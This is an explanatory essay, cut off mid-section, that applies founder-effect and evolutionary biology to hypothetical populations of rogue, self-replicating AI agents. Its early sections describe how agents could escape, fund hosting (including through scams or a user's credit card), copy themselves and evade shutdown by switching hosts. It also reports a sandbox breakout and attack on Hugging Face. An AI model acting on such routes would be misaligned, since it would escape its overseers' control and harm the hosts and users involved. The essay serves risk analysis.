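# Founder effects and the download of new weights in rogue AI populations

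## What a rogue AI population is and what its members are made of

A rogue AI population is a group of AI agents that operate without human control, pay for or seize their own computing power, and copy themselves. An agent here is a program that runs a language model in a loop. The model reads its instructions and the state of the task, picks an action, such as running a command or sending an email, gets the result, and picks the next action. Nobody has publicly reported such a population, but models have copied themselves in controlled tests. If a population did form, its members would multiply with occasional changes, which is the situation evolutionary biology describes.

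The founder effect is the loss of genetic variation that occurs when a few individuals start a new population. A rogue AI population would probably start from a single model. Its agents might later download other models, much as bacteria often take up genes from organisms that are not their parents, a process called horizontal gene transfer. How far these comparisons hold depends first on what the agents consist of and what passes from one copy to the next.

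### From one loose agent to many

The scenario takes its name from *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, published in November 2024 by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In it, an agent gets loose, obtains computing power, multiplies and resists shutdown. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an Australian government report, uses "rogue replication" for much the same sequence, ending in a self-sustaining population. METR had an older threat model, Autonomous Replication and Adaptation, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote their own versions. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) compares these threat models and identifies acquiring resources, self-replication and self-improvement as the abilities that matter across them.

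An agent could get loose in several ways. It might copy its own weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model, off its developer's servers. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay about agents that could spread without copying their weights, says this is difficult because weight files are very large and some companies have begun to guard against it. A person might also release an agent on purpose. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) treats this as a separate threat from an agent escaping on its own initiative, which it says faces extra barriers because current systems may have no lasting motivation to replicate. Finally, the owner of an ordinary agent might stop watching it.

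A loose agent then needs somewhere to run. *Personality Self-Replicators* lists ways to get hosting or the money for it: free hosting plans, a credit card the user left with the agent, gig work, prediction markets, new cryptocurrency tokens and scams. Many early attempts by agents to earn money failed and some succeeded, though according to the essay, hype and fact are very hard to separate here.

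Multiplying is the easier part, at least for an agent that rents its model from a company. In the essay's harmless example, Alice tells her agent, BobClaw, to make a copy of itself. While she sleeps, BobClaw uses her account with a hosting company to set up a server, downloads the public agent software onto it, copies its own text files across and starts the program. The result is two running agents with the same personality.

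Stopping one such copy is simple if somebody notices it. The hosting company can switch off the server, the model's provider can refuse its requests, or a payment company can block its money. The agent may be able to get round each of these by switching to another host, model or token. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* warns that when copies are spread over many machines in many places, no single action can shut them all down.

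### What has happened and what has not

Headlines in 2026 used "rogue AI" for several things. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) distinguishes four: breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. Breaking in means gaining unauthorised access to someone else's system, as human criminals and computer worms do every day. Breaking out means getting out of the enclosure in which a developer has confined the model. Both had happened by October 2026, when Sourbut wrote that full escape and insider infiltration "remain hypothetical but perhaps nearby".

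A rogue population needs full escape, because its members have to keep running where their developer cannot switch them off. In the year's best-known incident, models carried out a large attack without fully escaping. OpenAI models under test broke out of a sandbox (a closed environment with no internet access) and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. About 1,200 agents found one another on a secret message board and roughly 700 joined the attack, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). The agents had a hierarchy, but OpenAI had launched them, and they worked within the test's computing budgets.

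Nothing in the later coverage clearly goes further. *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories* (Miner, 2026), from the end of November, sorts the year's escape headlines into a break in containment, a badly configured evaluation, a failure of trust between a coding tool and its host machine, and a controlled study with a decoy. None of these is a self-sustaining population. The absence of reports is only moderately good evidence that no such population exists, since a small one that did no visible harm would look to a hosting company like any other web application that sends requests to a language model.

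### The parts of an agent

OpenClaw, a free agent program released in January 2026, is a convenient example because its parts are stored in separate files that anyone can read. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes several OpenClaw agents at Northeastern University. Some run on Anthropic's Claude and others on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download).

The **weights** are by far the largest part. A model with 500 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up about one terabyte. AI companies make them in training runs that few others could pay for. Copies of a weights file are exact, so an agent that carries its own weights passes them on without mutation. An agent that rents its model passes on only the model's name and perhaps an account key. Its copies send their requests to the same provider, and if the provider alters or withdraws the model, they all change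 on the same day, without any selection.

An **adapter** is a small file of extra weights that changes how a particular base model behaves. A model stores its weights in large tables, and a table with *d* rows and *d* columns holds *d*² numbers. Training a common low-rank adapter leaves that table unchanged and produces two thin tables, one *d* by *r* and the other *r* by *d*, with *r* much smaller than *d*. Their product has the same shape as the original table, and the program adds the two together. The adapter therefore holds 2*dr* numbers for each such table. With *d* = 8,192 and *r* = 16, that is about 262,000 numbers instead of 67 million, or 0.4 per cent. At that ratio, an adapter for a one-terabyte model would be about four gigabytes, and smaller if it changed only some of the tables. Anyone with the base weights and modest computing power can make one. A copy of the AI inherits the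 adapter if the file is copied too, but the adapter is useless without the base model it was trained for.

The **scaffold** is the program around the model that gives it tools, memory and the loop in which it acts. *Personality Self-Replicators* expresses doubt that any human knew all of OpenClaw's scaffold, which had 8,000 files and 4.7 million words at the time of publication. Volunteers maintain it and use coding agents to write much of it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also describes an alternative, Hermes, an open-source agent from March 2026 that writes new skills for itself based on what its user does. A parent need not pass on its scaffold, because the copy can download one from the public repository or from a duplicate made by another user. OpenClaw had 51,000 such duplicates when *Personality Self-Replicators* appeared. The copy may even get a newer version than its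 parent has, in which case the two differ because the software was updated.

**Tools** are programs the agent can call, such as a browser, a calendar or an email client. Some come with the scaffold and the agent installs others. When the agents at Bau Lab needed email, they found and installed a program that connects to an encrypted mail service, set it up and wrote down how they had done it. Increasingly, other agents also make the tools. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites work by the UK AI Security Institute on servers that offer tools to agents through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. The share of these servers with signs of AI authorship rose from 6 per cent in early 2025 to 62 per cent a year later.

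A copy does not always inherit its parent's tools. An installed program sits on one machine, so a copy on a new server starts without it unless the parent copies the whole disk. The copy still gets the parent's note on how to install the program and can follow it to do so.

The **identity files** are short texts that distinguish one agent from others on the same model and scaffold. In OpenClaw they include a file on personality and values, an operating manual, a file of long-term memories and a daily log. Together they take up about 50 kilobytes, or somewhat more once the agent has a history. The scaffold puts some of them into the model's input at every turn, and the agent reads the rest when a session begins. A person usually writes the first version, and the agent then edits it. One agent at the lab, Flux, instead took its initial form in a conversation with another agent. A copy inherits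 these files word for word and can begin to rewrite them within minutes.

Self-replication can therefore mean two different things. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reserves the term for a complete working replica: weights, application code and the software environment in which they run. The agents in *Personality Self-Replicators* copy only their identity files and rely on others for the rest. Over a slow ten-megabit-per-second home connection, one megabyte of identity files, a generous estimate, takes about a second to upload, while a terabyte of weights takes more than nine days. Copying only identity files also needs much less skill, so *Personality Self-Replicators* predicts that this kind of replication will appear first. An agent copied this way depends on a model that somebody else can switch off, unless it runs on an open-weight model.

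### What evolution by natural selection needs

A population whose members copy themselves evolves by natural selection only if it meets three conditions, which *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) applies to AI agents. The members must differ (variation), their copies must resemble them in those differences (inheritance), and members with some traits must leave more copies than members with others (unequal reproduction). Suppose a few agents have a note in their memory files on how to renew a free hosting account before it lapses. They lose fewer servers, so they leave more copies, which also have the note. After a while most of the population has the note without anyone having planned it.

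Evolution stops if any one of the three is missing. A million identical copies would be a large population and a serious problem, but they would not be evolving. Cadotte therefore requires more than growth as proof that a deployed population evolves. An observer would have to show that inherited differences affect which lineages, or lines of descent, leave descendants. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) predicts that copies which evade detection better or earn money more efficiently will replace the others. That follows if such copies exist, but the prediction is not evidence that they do.

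If one type of agent leaves 10 per cent more copies per generation than the rest, the ratio of that type to all the others grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation. If one agent in a thousand is of that type at the start, the type makes up half the population after about 73 generations. If it starts at one in a million, it takes about 145 generations, and if it is absent at the start, it never reaches half.

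Lo and Zhao (2026) prove a general result of this sort in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*. In their model, each individual inherits a fixed probability of choosing one of two actions, and a changing environment determines which action leaves offspring. Selection favours the lineages whose probabilities fit the environment best. Because selection can only spread a behaviour that some members already have, adaptation can take arbitrarily long when the best behaviour is rare at first. Adaptation no longer depends on rare types once individuals can learn during their lives and pass on what they have learned.

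Agents with identity files can pass on what they learn to some extent, since they write down what works and copy the notes. A rogue population would therefore not have to wait for chance mutations, as a uniform population of bacteria does. But the notes improve only how an agent uses its model. *Personality Self-Replicators* expects selection to make such agents better at surviving and spreading "within boundaries set by the capability levels of the underlying model". In a population with one founder, those boundaries are the same for every member because they all run the same model.

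A single founder is an assumption. Cadotte shows mathematically that unauthorised copies can keep increasing even if each line of them dies out, as long as a growing authorised population keeps producing new ones. Repeated leaks could sustain a rogue population in this way, but they would add little variety if they all came from the same product. Even the attack on Hugging Face involved only two models across hundreds of agents, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*.

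The weights of a young rogue population would thus have almost no variation for selection to act on. But Hugging Face and similar sites host thousands of other models, trained by other companies on different data, and an agent that can rent a server and install an email program may well be able to download one. Bacteria have no comparable collection to draw on, and the usual reasoning about founder effects does not account for one.

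## The founder effect in biology

The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr described the founder effect in 1942, in a passage that Tyler's *The Real Founder Effect* reprints. He used it to explain why isolated populations at the edge of a species' range can be uniform even when they are large. Their founders, sometimes a single fertilised female, had brought "only a very small proportion of the variability of the parent population". His example was the reef heron, which can be grey or white. Over most of its range, 10 to 30 per cent of the birds are white. The Marquesas Islands and New Zealand have only grey birds, while on the Tuamotu Islands half are white. Mayr thought these differences very likely went back to the birds that founded each population.

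The herons illustrate two consequences of a small founding population, and one can occur without the other. On the Marquesas, variation disappeared. On the Tuamotus, both colours survived, but the whole population inherited the founders' unusual mix. Founders can also pass on unusually high rates of genetic disease. *BRCA1/2 potential founder variants in the Jordanian population* lists several examples, including Tay-Sachs disease in Ashkenazi Jews and Ellis-van Creveld syndrome in the Amish. A disorder can become common without giving its carriers any advantage, because a few founders had the gene and their descendants multiplied.

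The founder effect overlaps with genetic drift and population bottlenecks. Genetic drift is random change in how common each variant is. It occurs in every finite population because some individuals leave more offspring by luck. A founding is one severe round of drift. *Genomic investigations of successful invasions* (Kołodziejczyk, Fijarczyk and colleagues, 2025) defines a bottleneck in its glossary as a sudden fall in population size that reduces genetic diversity. A bottleneck can happen to a population that never moves, whereas founders start a new population and usually leave a larger one behind, from which more migrants may come later.

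Inbreeding is mating between relatives. It is common in colonies started by a few individuals, because all the members are soon related, and it does harm when offspring inherit the same faulty gene from both parents. Organisms that copy themselves do not mate, so a population of clones can undergo a founder effect without inbreeding. Some of the damage that biologists report in small populations comes from inbreeding and therefore has no counterpart among copied AI files.

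### How much variation the founders bring

The arithmetic is simplest for asexual founders, which pass on their whole genome. Suppose a share *p* of the source population carries some variant, and *n* randomly chosen members leave to found a colony. Each founder lacks the variant with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them lack it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that the variant reaches the colony is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

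A second formula gives the diversity index, the chance that two randomly drawn members are of different types. Suppose the index is *H*₀ in the source population and each of the *n* founders leaves the same number of descendants. Two random members of the grown colony come from the same founder with probability 1/*n*, and are then identical. Otherwise they come from different founders, which differ with probability *H*₀. The expected index in the colony is therefore *H*₀(1 − 1/*n*). NIMBioS's *POPULATION BOTTLENECKS* gives a version for sexual species with 2*N* in place of *n*, because each animal carries two copies of every gene.

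| Founders | Chance of arrival, variant carried by 10% of the source | Chance of arrival, variant carried by 0.1% | Expected share of diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 2 | 19% | 0.2% | 50% |
| 10 | 65% | 1% | 90% |
| 30 | 96% | 3% | 97% |

A colony with a single founder has no diversity, however varied the source population. Ten founders preserve most of that population's diversity, but they almost always lack its rare variants, one of which the colony may need later. If one of the ten does carry a variant found in one in a thousand members of the source population, that variant starts out in a tenth of the colony, a hundred times its former share.

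Diversity also depends on how quickly the population grows after its founding, because each generation in which it stays tiny acts as another bottleneck. Nei, Maruyama and Chakraborty modelled this in 1975 for sexual populations that began with two or ten individuals and then grew quickly or slowly. According to Memorial University's summary, *Effect of Bottlenecks on heterozygosity (Chakraborty et al. 1975)*, a population that starts with ten founders and doubles every generation loses very little diversity, while one that starts with two and grows slowly loses a great deal.

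Applying the asexual formula again in each generation, with members leaving copies at random, gives a similar result. Ten founders end up with about 81 per cent of the source's diversity if they double each generation, but only about 32 per cent if they grow by 10 per cent a generation. Fast growth does not help a colony with one founder, because it has no diversity to preserve.

All these formulas assume that founders are a random sample. Tyler points out that they may not be, since the first individuals to cross a barrier are probably unusually strong. Similarly, an AI model that escaped through its own efforts would probably be better at escaping than most models.

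### Why selection needs inherited differences

The breeder's equation, *R* = *h*²*S*, relates the strength of selection on a trait to its result. *S* is the difference between the trait's average among the individuals that reproduce and its average in the whole population. *R* is how far the population's average moves by the next generation. The heritability, *h*², is the share of the variation in the trait that comes from inherited differences. It includes all inherited differences in organisms that copy themselves whole, but in sexual species it includes only the effects of genes that add up reliably from parent to offspring.

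Suppose the crayfish in a lake average 8 centimetres in length, and a hard winter kills so many small ones that the survivors average 9, so *S* is 1 centimetre. If inherited differences account for 40 per cent of the variation in length, *h*² is 0.4 and the next generation will average 8.4 centimetres. If the crayfish are clones of one another, *h*² is zero. The longer ones were longer because they were older or had found more food, so their offspring will average 8 centimetres however many small ones the winter killed.

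The equation predicts only one generation ahead and uses the heritability of a particular population in a particular environment. New mutations can raise heritability from zero. In sexual species, a bottleneck can also raise it, because a gene's effect may depend on which versions of other genes are present, and losing some of those versions can make the effect more consistent. Kołodziejczyk and colleagues mention a red seaweed, *Agarophyton vermiculophyllum*, in which this may have helped invading populations evolve tolerance of heat and low salinity. A colony with one asexual founder cannot benefit this way because it has no genetic differences between individuals for the bottleneck to bring out.

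### A clone that colonised Madagascar

By this reasoning, the marbled crayfish should be doing badly. It is an all-female species whose unfertilised eggs develop into genetic copies of the mother. According to Maiakovska, Andriantsoa and colleagues (2021), in *Genome analysis of the monoclonal marbled crayfish reveals genetic separation*, all known animals probably descend from an aquarium population founded in 1995. They sequenced animals from ten wild European populations and compared them with the oldest aquarium line. Each animal differed from that line at about 6,000 positions in a genome of 3.5 billion, or roughly one in 600,000. The density of differences is about ten times higher in clonal water fleas. When the team added further samples, including some from Madagascar, only 4 per cent of all the variants they found were in protein-coding DNA.

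The species has nevertheless spread fast. People first noticed it in Madagascar around 2006, and it now occupies 100,000 square kilometres there, across many kinds of habitat. Maiakovska and colleagues confirmed 15 stable wild populations in Europe. In one nine-hectare German lake they estimated 192,000 animals, with a standard error of 67,000, and their simulation suggested that such a population could build up in about four years.

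They favour the explanation that the clone has a "general-purpose genotype", a single set of genes that produces animals flexible enough to live in many different conditions. The clone also seems to have started with advantages. *The marbled crayfish as a paradigm for saltational speciation* reports that the clone has better life-history traits (traits such as growth and fertility) than the sexual species it came from.

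*Rapid Epigenetic Adaptation in Animals and Its Role in Invasiveness* argues that the crayfish have too little genetic variation for selection among genotypes to explain their success, so they very likely adapt through chemical marks that change how genes work without changing their sequence. This is mostly an argument by elimination, and it leaves out the simpler possibility that the founder could already tolerate all these habitats, so the species did not need to adapt to them.

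New mutations have begun to separate the Madagascan animals from the European ones, but Maiakovska and colleagues do not link any of those mutations to survival or reproduction. The crayfish is therefore good evidence that a clone can spread widely, but not evidence that it can evolve quickly.

### The genetic paradox of invasion

Biologists call it the genetic paradox of invasion when an introduced species thrives despite having only a few founders. *Is there a genetic paradox of biological invasion?* sets three conditions for a true case: the population must go through a bottleneck that reduces its genetic variation, avoid the usual problems of low variation, and adapt to its new environment. The crayfish meets the first two, but nobody has established that it meets the third.

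Many invasive populations lose little or no genetic diversity. Kołodziejczyk and colleagues reviewed 101 genomic studies of invasive populations published since 2015. Fifty-six of the studies reported bottlenecks, but only 19 of the 101 found a marked fall in diversity. Another 43 found that diversity had held up or fallen only slightly, and the rest made no comparison. These counts are rough because the review relied on each study's own description of diversity as "high" or "low", and many of the studies ran no statistical test.

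Repeated introductions seem to be the main reason for the difference. When animals or plants arrive several times from different places, the new populations meet and interbreed, and their combined diversity can exceed that of any one group of founders. Of the 80 studies that looked for such mixing, 61 found it. New mutation seems to have contributed much less. In 24 studies the useful variants came from the native range, while none clearly confirmed a helpful mutation that arose after arrival.

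Some invaders are genetically uniform. The brown seaweed *Sargassum muticum* has almost no genetic variation across most of its worldwide introduced range, according to *A Spectacular Northeast Pacific Invasion by a Low Genetic Diversity Parasite*.

*A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia* (2022) uses genetic and historical evidence to show that one introduction started the whole invasion after many earlier ones had failed to spread. The University of Cambridge's *Australian Rabbit Plague Puzzle Solved With DNA Profiling* puts the shipment at 24 animals, which arrived from England in 1859. If all of them were unrelated and bred equally, they would have kept 1 − 1/48, or about 98 per cent, of their source's diversity. They probably succeeded where earlier arrivals had failed because their wild ancestry suited them to life outdoors. Repeated introductions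 helped here too, but by bringing in different groups of founders until one happened to suit the conditions, rather than by mixing them.

A serious weakness of this evidence is that biologists mostly study invasions that succeeded. The successful clones may be a lucky few among many that never spread far. Wellband, Pettitt-Wade and colleagues, in *Differential invasion success in aquatic invasive species*, object that the studies behind the claim that diversity hardly matters rarely include failures. According to *Genetic diversity of a successful colonizer*, only 2 to 3 per cent of introduced species settle in and then become invasive. *Small founding number and low genetic diversity in an introduced species* describes the speckled dace, a small fish that has had limited success as an invader. About ten founders gave rise to a population of thousands with low diversity, but this single case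 cannot show that low diversity limited its success.

### Twelve populations from one bacterium

Richard Lenski's experiment with the bacterium *E. coli* also began with no diversity, but it has lasted for far more generations than the crayfish has. In 1988 Lenski let a single bacterium divide into identical clones and, as UT Austin (2022) describes, put them into 12 flasks of sugary liquid. Six of the populations differ from the other six by a marker that has no effect on growth. Every day a researcher moves 1 per cent of each population into fresh liquid. The bacteria multiply a hundredfold, which takes about 6.7 generations, and then run out of sugar. The experiment passed 82,000 generations in September 2025, when it returned to Michigan State University, according to LTEE's *Return of the coli* (2025).

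Unlike many bacteria in nature, these bacteria cannot take up genes from others. Lenski (2017) explains in *What is adaptation by natural selection?* that spontaneous mutation supplies all the variation. The experiment therefore measures how far a population that starts from a clone can evolve with mutation as its only source of variation.

It carried them a long way. Fitness in the experiment means growth rate relative to a reference strain when the two compete in the same flask. After 50,000 generations a typical population was about 70 per cent fitter than the ancestor. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, give a curve that fits the data well:

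*w* = (0.00515*t* + 1)^0.095

Here *w* is fitness relative to the ancestor and *t* is the number of generations. The curve predicts a gain of 26 per cent in the first 2,000 generations, which took about 300 days, and 46 per cent by generation 10,000. Between generations 50,000 and 60,000 it predicts a further gain of under 2 per cent. Lenski and colleagues measured a gain of 2.7 per cent over that period.

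A clone can adapt quickly if it has enough members and short generations. Lenski estimates that each population has produced billions of mutations. Half the populations evolved higher mutation rates and improved slightly faster than the others, so the extra variation seems to have helped.

The populations had much more trouble with an improvement that needed several changes at once. The liquid has always contained citrate, a second possible food, but *E. coli* cannot normally take it up when oxygen is present. One population evolved the ability after about 31,000 generations, or more than 12 years of daily transfers. None of the other 11 had done so by generation 66,000. The bacteria needed a DNA rearrangement that switched on a transporter gene when oxygen was present, and they needed certain other mutations before they could grow well on citrate. That combination was unlikely even after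 billions of single mutations.

### Slow adaptation and shared weaknesses

A uniform population can still spread despite the founder effect. If the founder suits the place, or is flexible enough to suit many places, its copies can multiply without adapting. The effect matters when conditions change in a way the founder could not handle. The population then has to produce the variation it lacks, and how long that takes depends on its size, its generation time and how many changes adaptation requires.

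Until it does, every member has the same weakness. *Evolutionary dynamics of tree invasions* makes the standard argument that genetically varied populations are more likely than clones to survive pests and diseases, though it also notes that single genotypes have started many plant invasions. Some invaders multiply enormously and then collapse. *No genetic erosion after five generations for Impatiens glandulifera populations* suggests that populations with little genetic variation may collapse this way when the pressures on them change, but other causes, such as running out of food, are also possible.

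Australia's rabbits show how much inherited variation can help a population. In 1950 the authorities released the myxoma virus, which cut rabbit numbers by more than 90 per cent, according to *Quantifying resistance to myxomatosis in wild rabbits produces novel evolutionary insights*. European rabbits elsewhere were vulnerable too, so the small number of founders was not the cause. Within two years, the virologist Frank Fenner found that the rabbits were evolving resistance, because some had survived thanks to genes that they could pass on. If the rabbits had been perfect clones of one another, the survivors would only have been lucky, and their offspring would have been just as vulnerable to the next outbreak.

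If a rogue AI population began with one general-purpose model, that model would be a fair counterpart to the crayfish's general-purpose genotype, since the same weights can handle many tasks and settings. Such a population could plausibly grow large before its uniformity became a disadvantage. That would happen if somebody found a defence that exploited a flaw in the weights, because every copy would have the flaw and exact copying would not produce mutations like those that rescued Lenski's bacteria.

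## What can vary among copies of one model

AI agents can copy their weights far more faithfully than any organism copies its genes. After copying a file, a computer can calculate a short fingerprint, called a hash, from both the original and the copy. If even one digit is wrong, the two hashes will almost certainly differ, and the agent can discard the copy and try again. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, concludes that a model that reproduces by copying its own weights file cannot evolve, because its offspring never differ from it.

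An agent could still change the weight file on purpose, for example by storing each weight with fewer digits so that the model fits on a cheaper machine. Its copies would inherit the smaller file. This would help an agent short of money, but rounding the weights would not give the model new abilities.

Members of a population with one founder can also differ in what they happen to do, their text files, their scaffolds and any training they add. Their copies inherit only some of these differences.

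### Random changes to the weights

Hintze, who studies artificial life, tested what happens when language models reproduce imperfectly. In the main design, a model's genome is a short computer program that the model has memorised. A closed test environment, which Hintze calls the box, prompts the model with "Let there be life!", and the model writes out its genome. The box runs that text as a program, which trains a new model from scratch to write the same text. Because the model picks each character partly at random, it sometimes gets one wrong, and the next model learns the mistake.

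The first of these models had 1.2 million weights and stored only its own genome. In each of three generations, 14 or 15 of the 20 offspring were exact copies. The others all had fatal mutations, because almost any random change breaks a program. One offspring saved its new model as "ox.tering.model" instead of "offspring.model", so the box never found it.

Hintze built a deliberately poor copier, with about 27,000 weights, so that selection could improve it. Only 5.5 per cent of its offspring were exact copies. Its settings, such as how fast a new model learns, were in lines of code that a mutation could alter without breaking the program. A population of 100 copiers then competed with equal computing budgets, so those that copied accurately and used little computation left the most working offspring. After 16 generations, 92 per cent of offspring were exact copies. Two mutations accounted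 for the rise, and all 88 working members of the last generation had both.

Selection had therefore worked, but it had mostly reduced the mutation rate, whereas half of Lenski's bacterial populations evolved higher rates. Another of Hintze's designs showed that a program, unlike an organism, can stop mutating altogether. In that design, the weights themselves were the genome. Each model had about 10,800 weights, and it wrote both a program that copied them with small random changes and a set of instructions for a simple game of catching falling blocks. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates, from three in a million to one in ten thousand per weight, for up to 5,000 generations.

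The working models at first handled half of the blocks correctly and reached only 57 to 60 per cent on average. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out because harmful changes built up faster than selection removed them. Twelve survived because their models all evolved to write a comment mark into the line of code that altered the weights, which switched the line off. From then on they copied themselves perfectly and did not evolve.

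Mutation worked much better when it affected only the part that needed to improve. In a separate lineage, Hintze's program varied about 4 of the 64 letters that controlled the game and changed little else in the genome. That lineage played perfectly after 107 steps.

A rogue agent with 500 billion weights would be over 400,000 times the size of the largest model Hintze evolved, and its weights would store general knowledge that no short genome could hold. Hintze also tried a real language model, Qwen3-0.6B, which generated text to train a newly made child. After about two days of training on a rented data-centre chip, the child's lead over guessing on standard tests was roughly a third of its parent's. An agent that can copy its weights in full has little reason to reproduce this way.

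The experiments are therefore a poor guide to how a rogue population would behave, but they give some reason to think that random mutation of the weights would not help it much. Most mutations were harmful, and selection favoured copiers that introduced no mutations.

### Chance differences between identical agents

Two agents with the same weights and the same files can still act differently. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It gives every possible token *v* a score *z*ᵥ, and the program around it usually picks one at random with probability

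*p*(*v*) = exp(*z*ᵥ/τ) / Σ exp(*z*/τ)

where the sum runs over all tokens and τ is a setting called the temperature. If only two tokens are possible, with scores of 2 and 1, the program picks the first 73 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1 and 62 per cent of the time at a temperature of 2. A single early choice can send two agents to different hosting companies.

Copies do not inherit differences that arise by chance. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) points out that repeated answers from a fixed model and prompt come from the same probability distribution. If one agent happens to pick a good host and another a bad one, their copies are still equally likely to pick well. The agents are like cloned crayfish that grew to different lengths because some found more food.

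Random sampling leads copies of one model to make different choices, much as mutation produces variation in bacteria. When an agent records a lucky choice in its identity files, its later copies can inherit that choice. How useful this variation is depends on how widely the model's choices range.

A model's answers to the same open-ended question vary fairly little. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues asked each model 100 such questions, 50 times each. They measured how similar the answers were by turning each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Identical answers score 1. In 79 per cent of cases, the average similarity between a model's answers to one question was above 0.8, while randomly paired answers from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

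Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this comparison makes the models look more repetitive than they are. They got almost the same average, 0.805, from 15 newer models, but found that two answers to the same question score about 0.7 even when they express different ideas. Some concentration remains after allowing for this. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models compared it to a river in 80.5 per cent of answers. The other 36 comparisons came largely from five models that tended to offer several metaphors at once.

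Rare answers matter more to evolution than the average answer, because selection can spread a rare choice once an agent has recorded it. Schaeffer and colleagues did not test whether each model has its own set of rare answers. A study of metaphors also cannot show how often an agent would find an unusual way to earn money.

### What the identity files can change

*Personality Self-Replicators* treats any edit to an agent's identity files as a mutation, even a line added at the end. Most changes to these files, which total about 50 kilobytes of text, are harmless because a language model can usually follow text that contains a mistake. The essay predicts that such agents will "mutate quite freely and still function", unlike Hintze's programs, and that they will combine parts of one another's files.

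Agents can also choose their edits deliberately. One commenter on the essay expects them often to consider what changes would help them and then launch a copy with those changes. If they judge well, a useful variant can appear in far fewer generations than random mutation would need. The underlying model still limits how much copies can vary, and how tight that limit is depends partly on how much a different text changes the model's behavior.

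Several recent studies have tested this with personas, descriptions of a character for the model to play. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,144 personas with 26 attributes each, such as age, politics and hobbies. They had eight models answer a 44-question personality test as each persona and compared the results with answers from 2,058 people.

The text had a strong effect on individual answers. In the models that followed their personas most closely, personas assigned a high level of a trait scored more than six standard deviations above those assigned a low level. Psychologists consider a gap of two standard deviations huge. Yet in seven of the eight models, the personas as a group varied in fewer ways than people do. Xiao and colleagues estimated that people's answers varied in 14.4 independent directions, and these models' answers in only 4.6 to 7.3.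 The eighth model's answers varied more than people's, but it followed its personas poorly and gave few human-like sets of answers. Adding more personas barely increased the variety. On 17 of 131 moral questions, one small model gave the same answer for all 1,144 personas.

Özkan (2026), in *Distribution-First Population Simulation*, found a similar pull towards a default choice in characters based on 2,414 real people who had answered a survey in Turkey. In one test, characters built from these people's values had to say how they would vote in a past national election. The largest party had won 42.6 per cent of the vote, but 88 per cent of the characters chose it. When Özkan raised the temperature, the spread of the characters' survey answers stayed at about half that of real people's. Temperature makes each character less predictable without making the characters differ more from one another.

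The characters' details still had some influence on their choices. When the characters booked flights, 80 per cent took the cheapest, but 32 per cent of the richest group paid for comfort, against 7 per cent of the middle group. Longer descriptions do not necessarily make characters more varied, and *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) found that adding attributes made a model's personas more alike. Rewording the task can increase variety more. The best of five rewordings that Schaeffer and colleagues tried raised one measure of the spread within a model's answers by 66 per cent, though they could not show that it produced more distinct ideas.

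All these studies test opinions, role play or creative writing, whereas a rogue agent's identity files would matter mostly for practical reasons. A note on how to renew a server works whether or not the agent has a distinctive personality. The studies do suggest that most copies will fall back on the same default where the files leave a choice open. Little is known about how varied working agents become after months of writing their own notes. *How to Model AI Agents as Personas?* (Amin, Salminen and Jansen, 2026) makes the same point about agents on Moltbook, a social network built for them.

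### Further training

An agent can also train the model further, directly or through an adapter, and pass on the changed file. Training changes the weights in a chosen direction, so it is much less likely than random mutation to break the model.

An April 2026 post, *persona self replication experiment*, describes a test in which a persona directed such training. The experimenters took an "awakened" AI character from Reddit and trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to suit it. The character then specified, with help from Claude Sonnet 4.5, what a successor should preserve. The two models produced 50 conversations to fit that specification, and the experimenters trained ordinary GPT-4o on them.

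To measure the result, the researchers asked each model to rate seven possible identities from −2 to +2. Before training and without any prompt about the character, GPT-4o rated the awakened identity 1.08 points below the average of the other six. After training, it rated that identity 1.38 points above the average. Training on the same conversations had much less effect on Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model, whose preference for the awakened identity was 0.25 before training and 0.42 after.

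In another test, the original saw its own answer next to the successor's and had to say which was its own. When the successor also had the character's prompt, the original was right in 58 per cent of 50 trials, which is no better than chance. When the successor didn't have the prompt, the original was right 98 per cent of the time. When untrained GPT-4o had the prompt, the original picked its own answer in only 22 per cent of trials. The prompt therefore accounted for much of the resemblance.

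The experiment shows that an agent can help choose what training will pass on if it has a capable helper and someone provides access to training. It did not test whether the successor gained any skill. A rogue agent with open weights could train them on rented computers, but it would need good training material. Hintze notes that models trained only on text from other models tend to lose rare knowledge. Records of what had worked for the population would be more useful than such text because they contain information the founder did not have.

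Hintze considers training copied weights to be the remaining way large models might change over generations, but did not test it. Training copies is the main way a population could diversify its weights without obtaining any from outside. Even then, each lineage would start from the same model and would have to pay for its own training.

### Large gains from the scaffold alone

The Darwin Gödel Machine is the best evidence that a population with fixed weights can adapt quickly. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. They kept the model's weights fixed throughout and began with one simple coding agent, which had a tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files.

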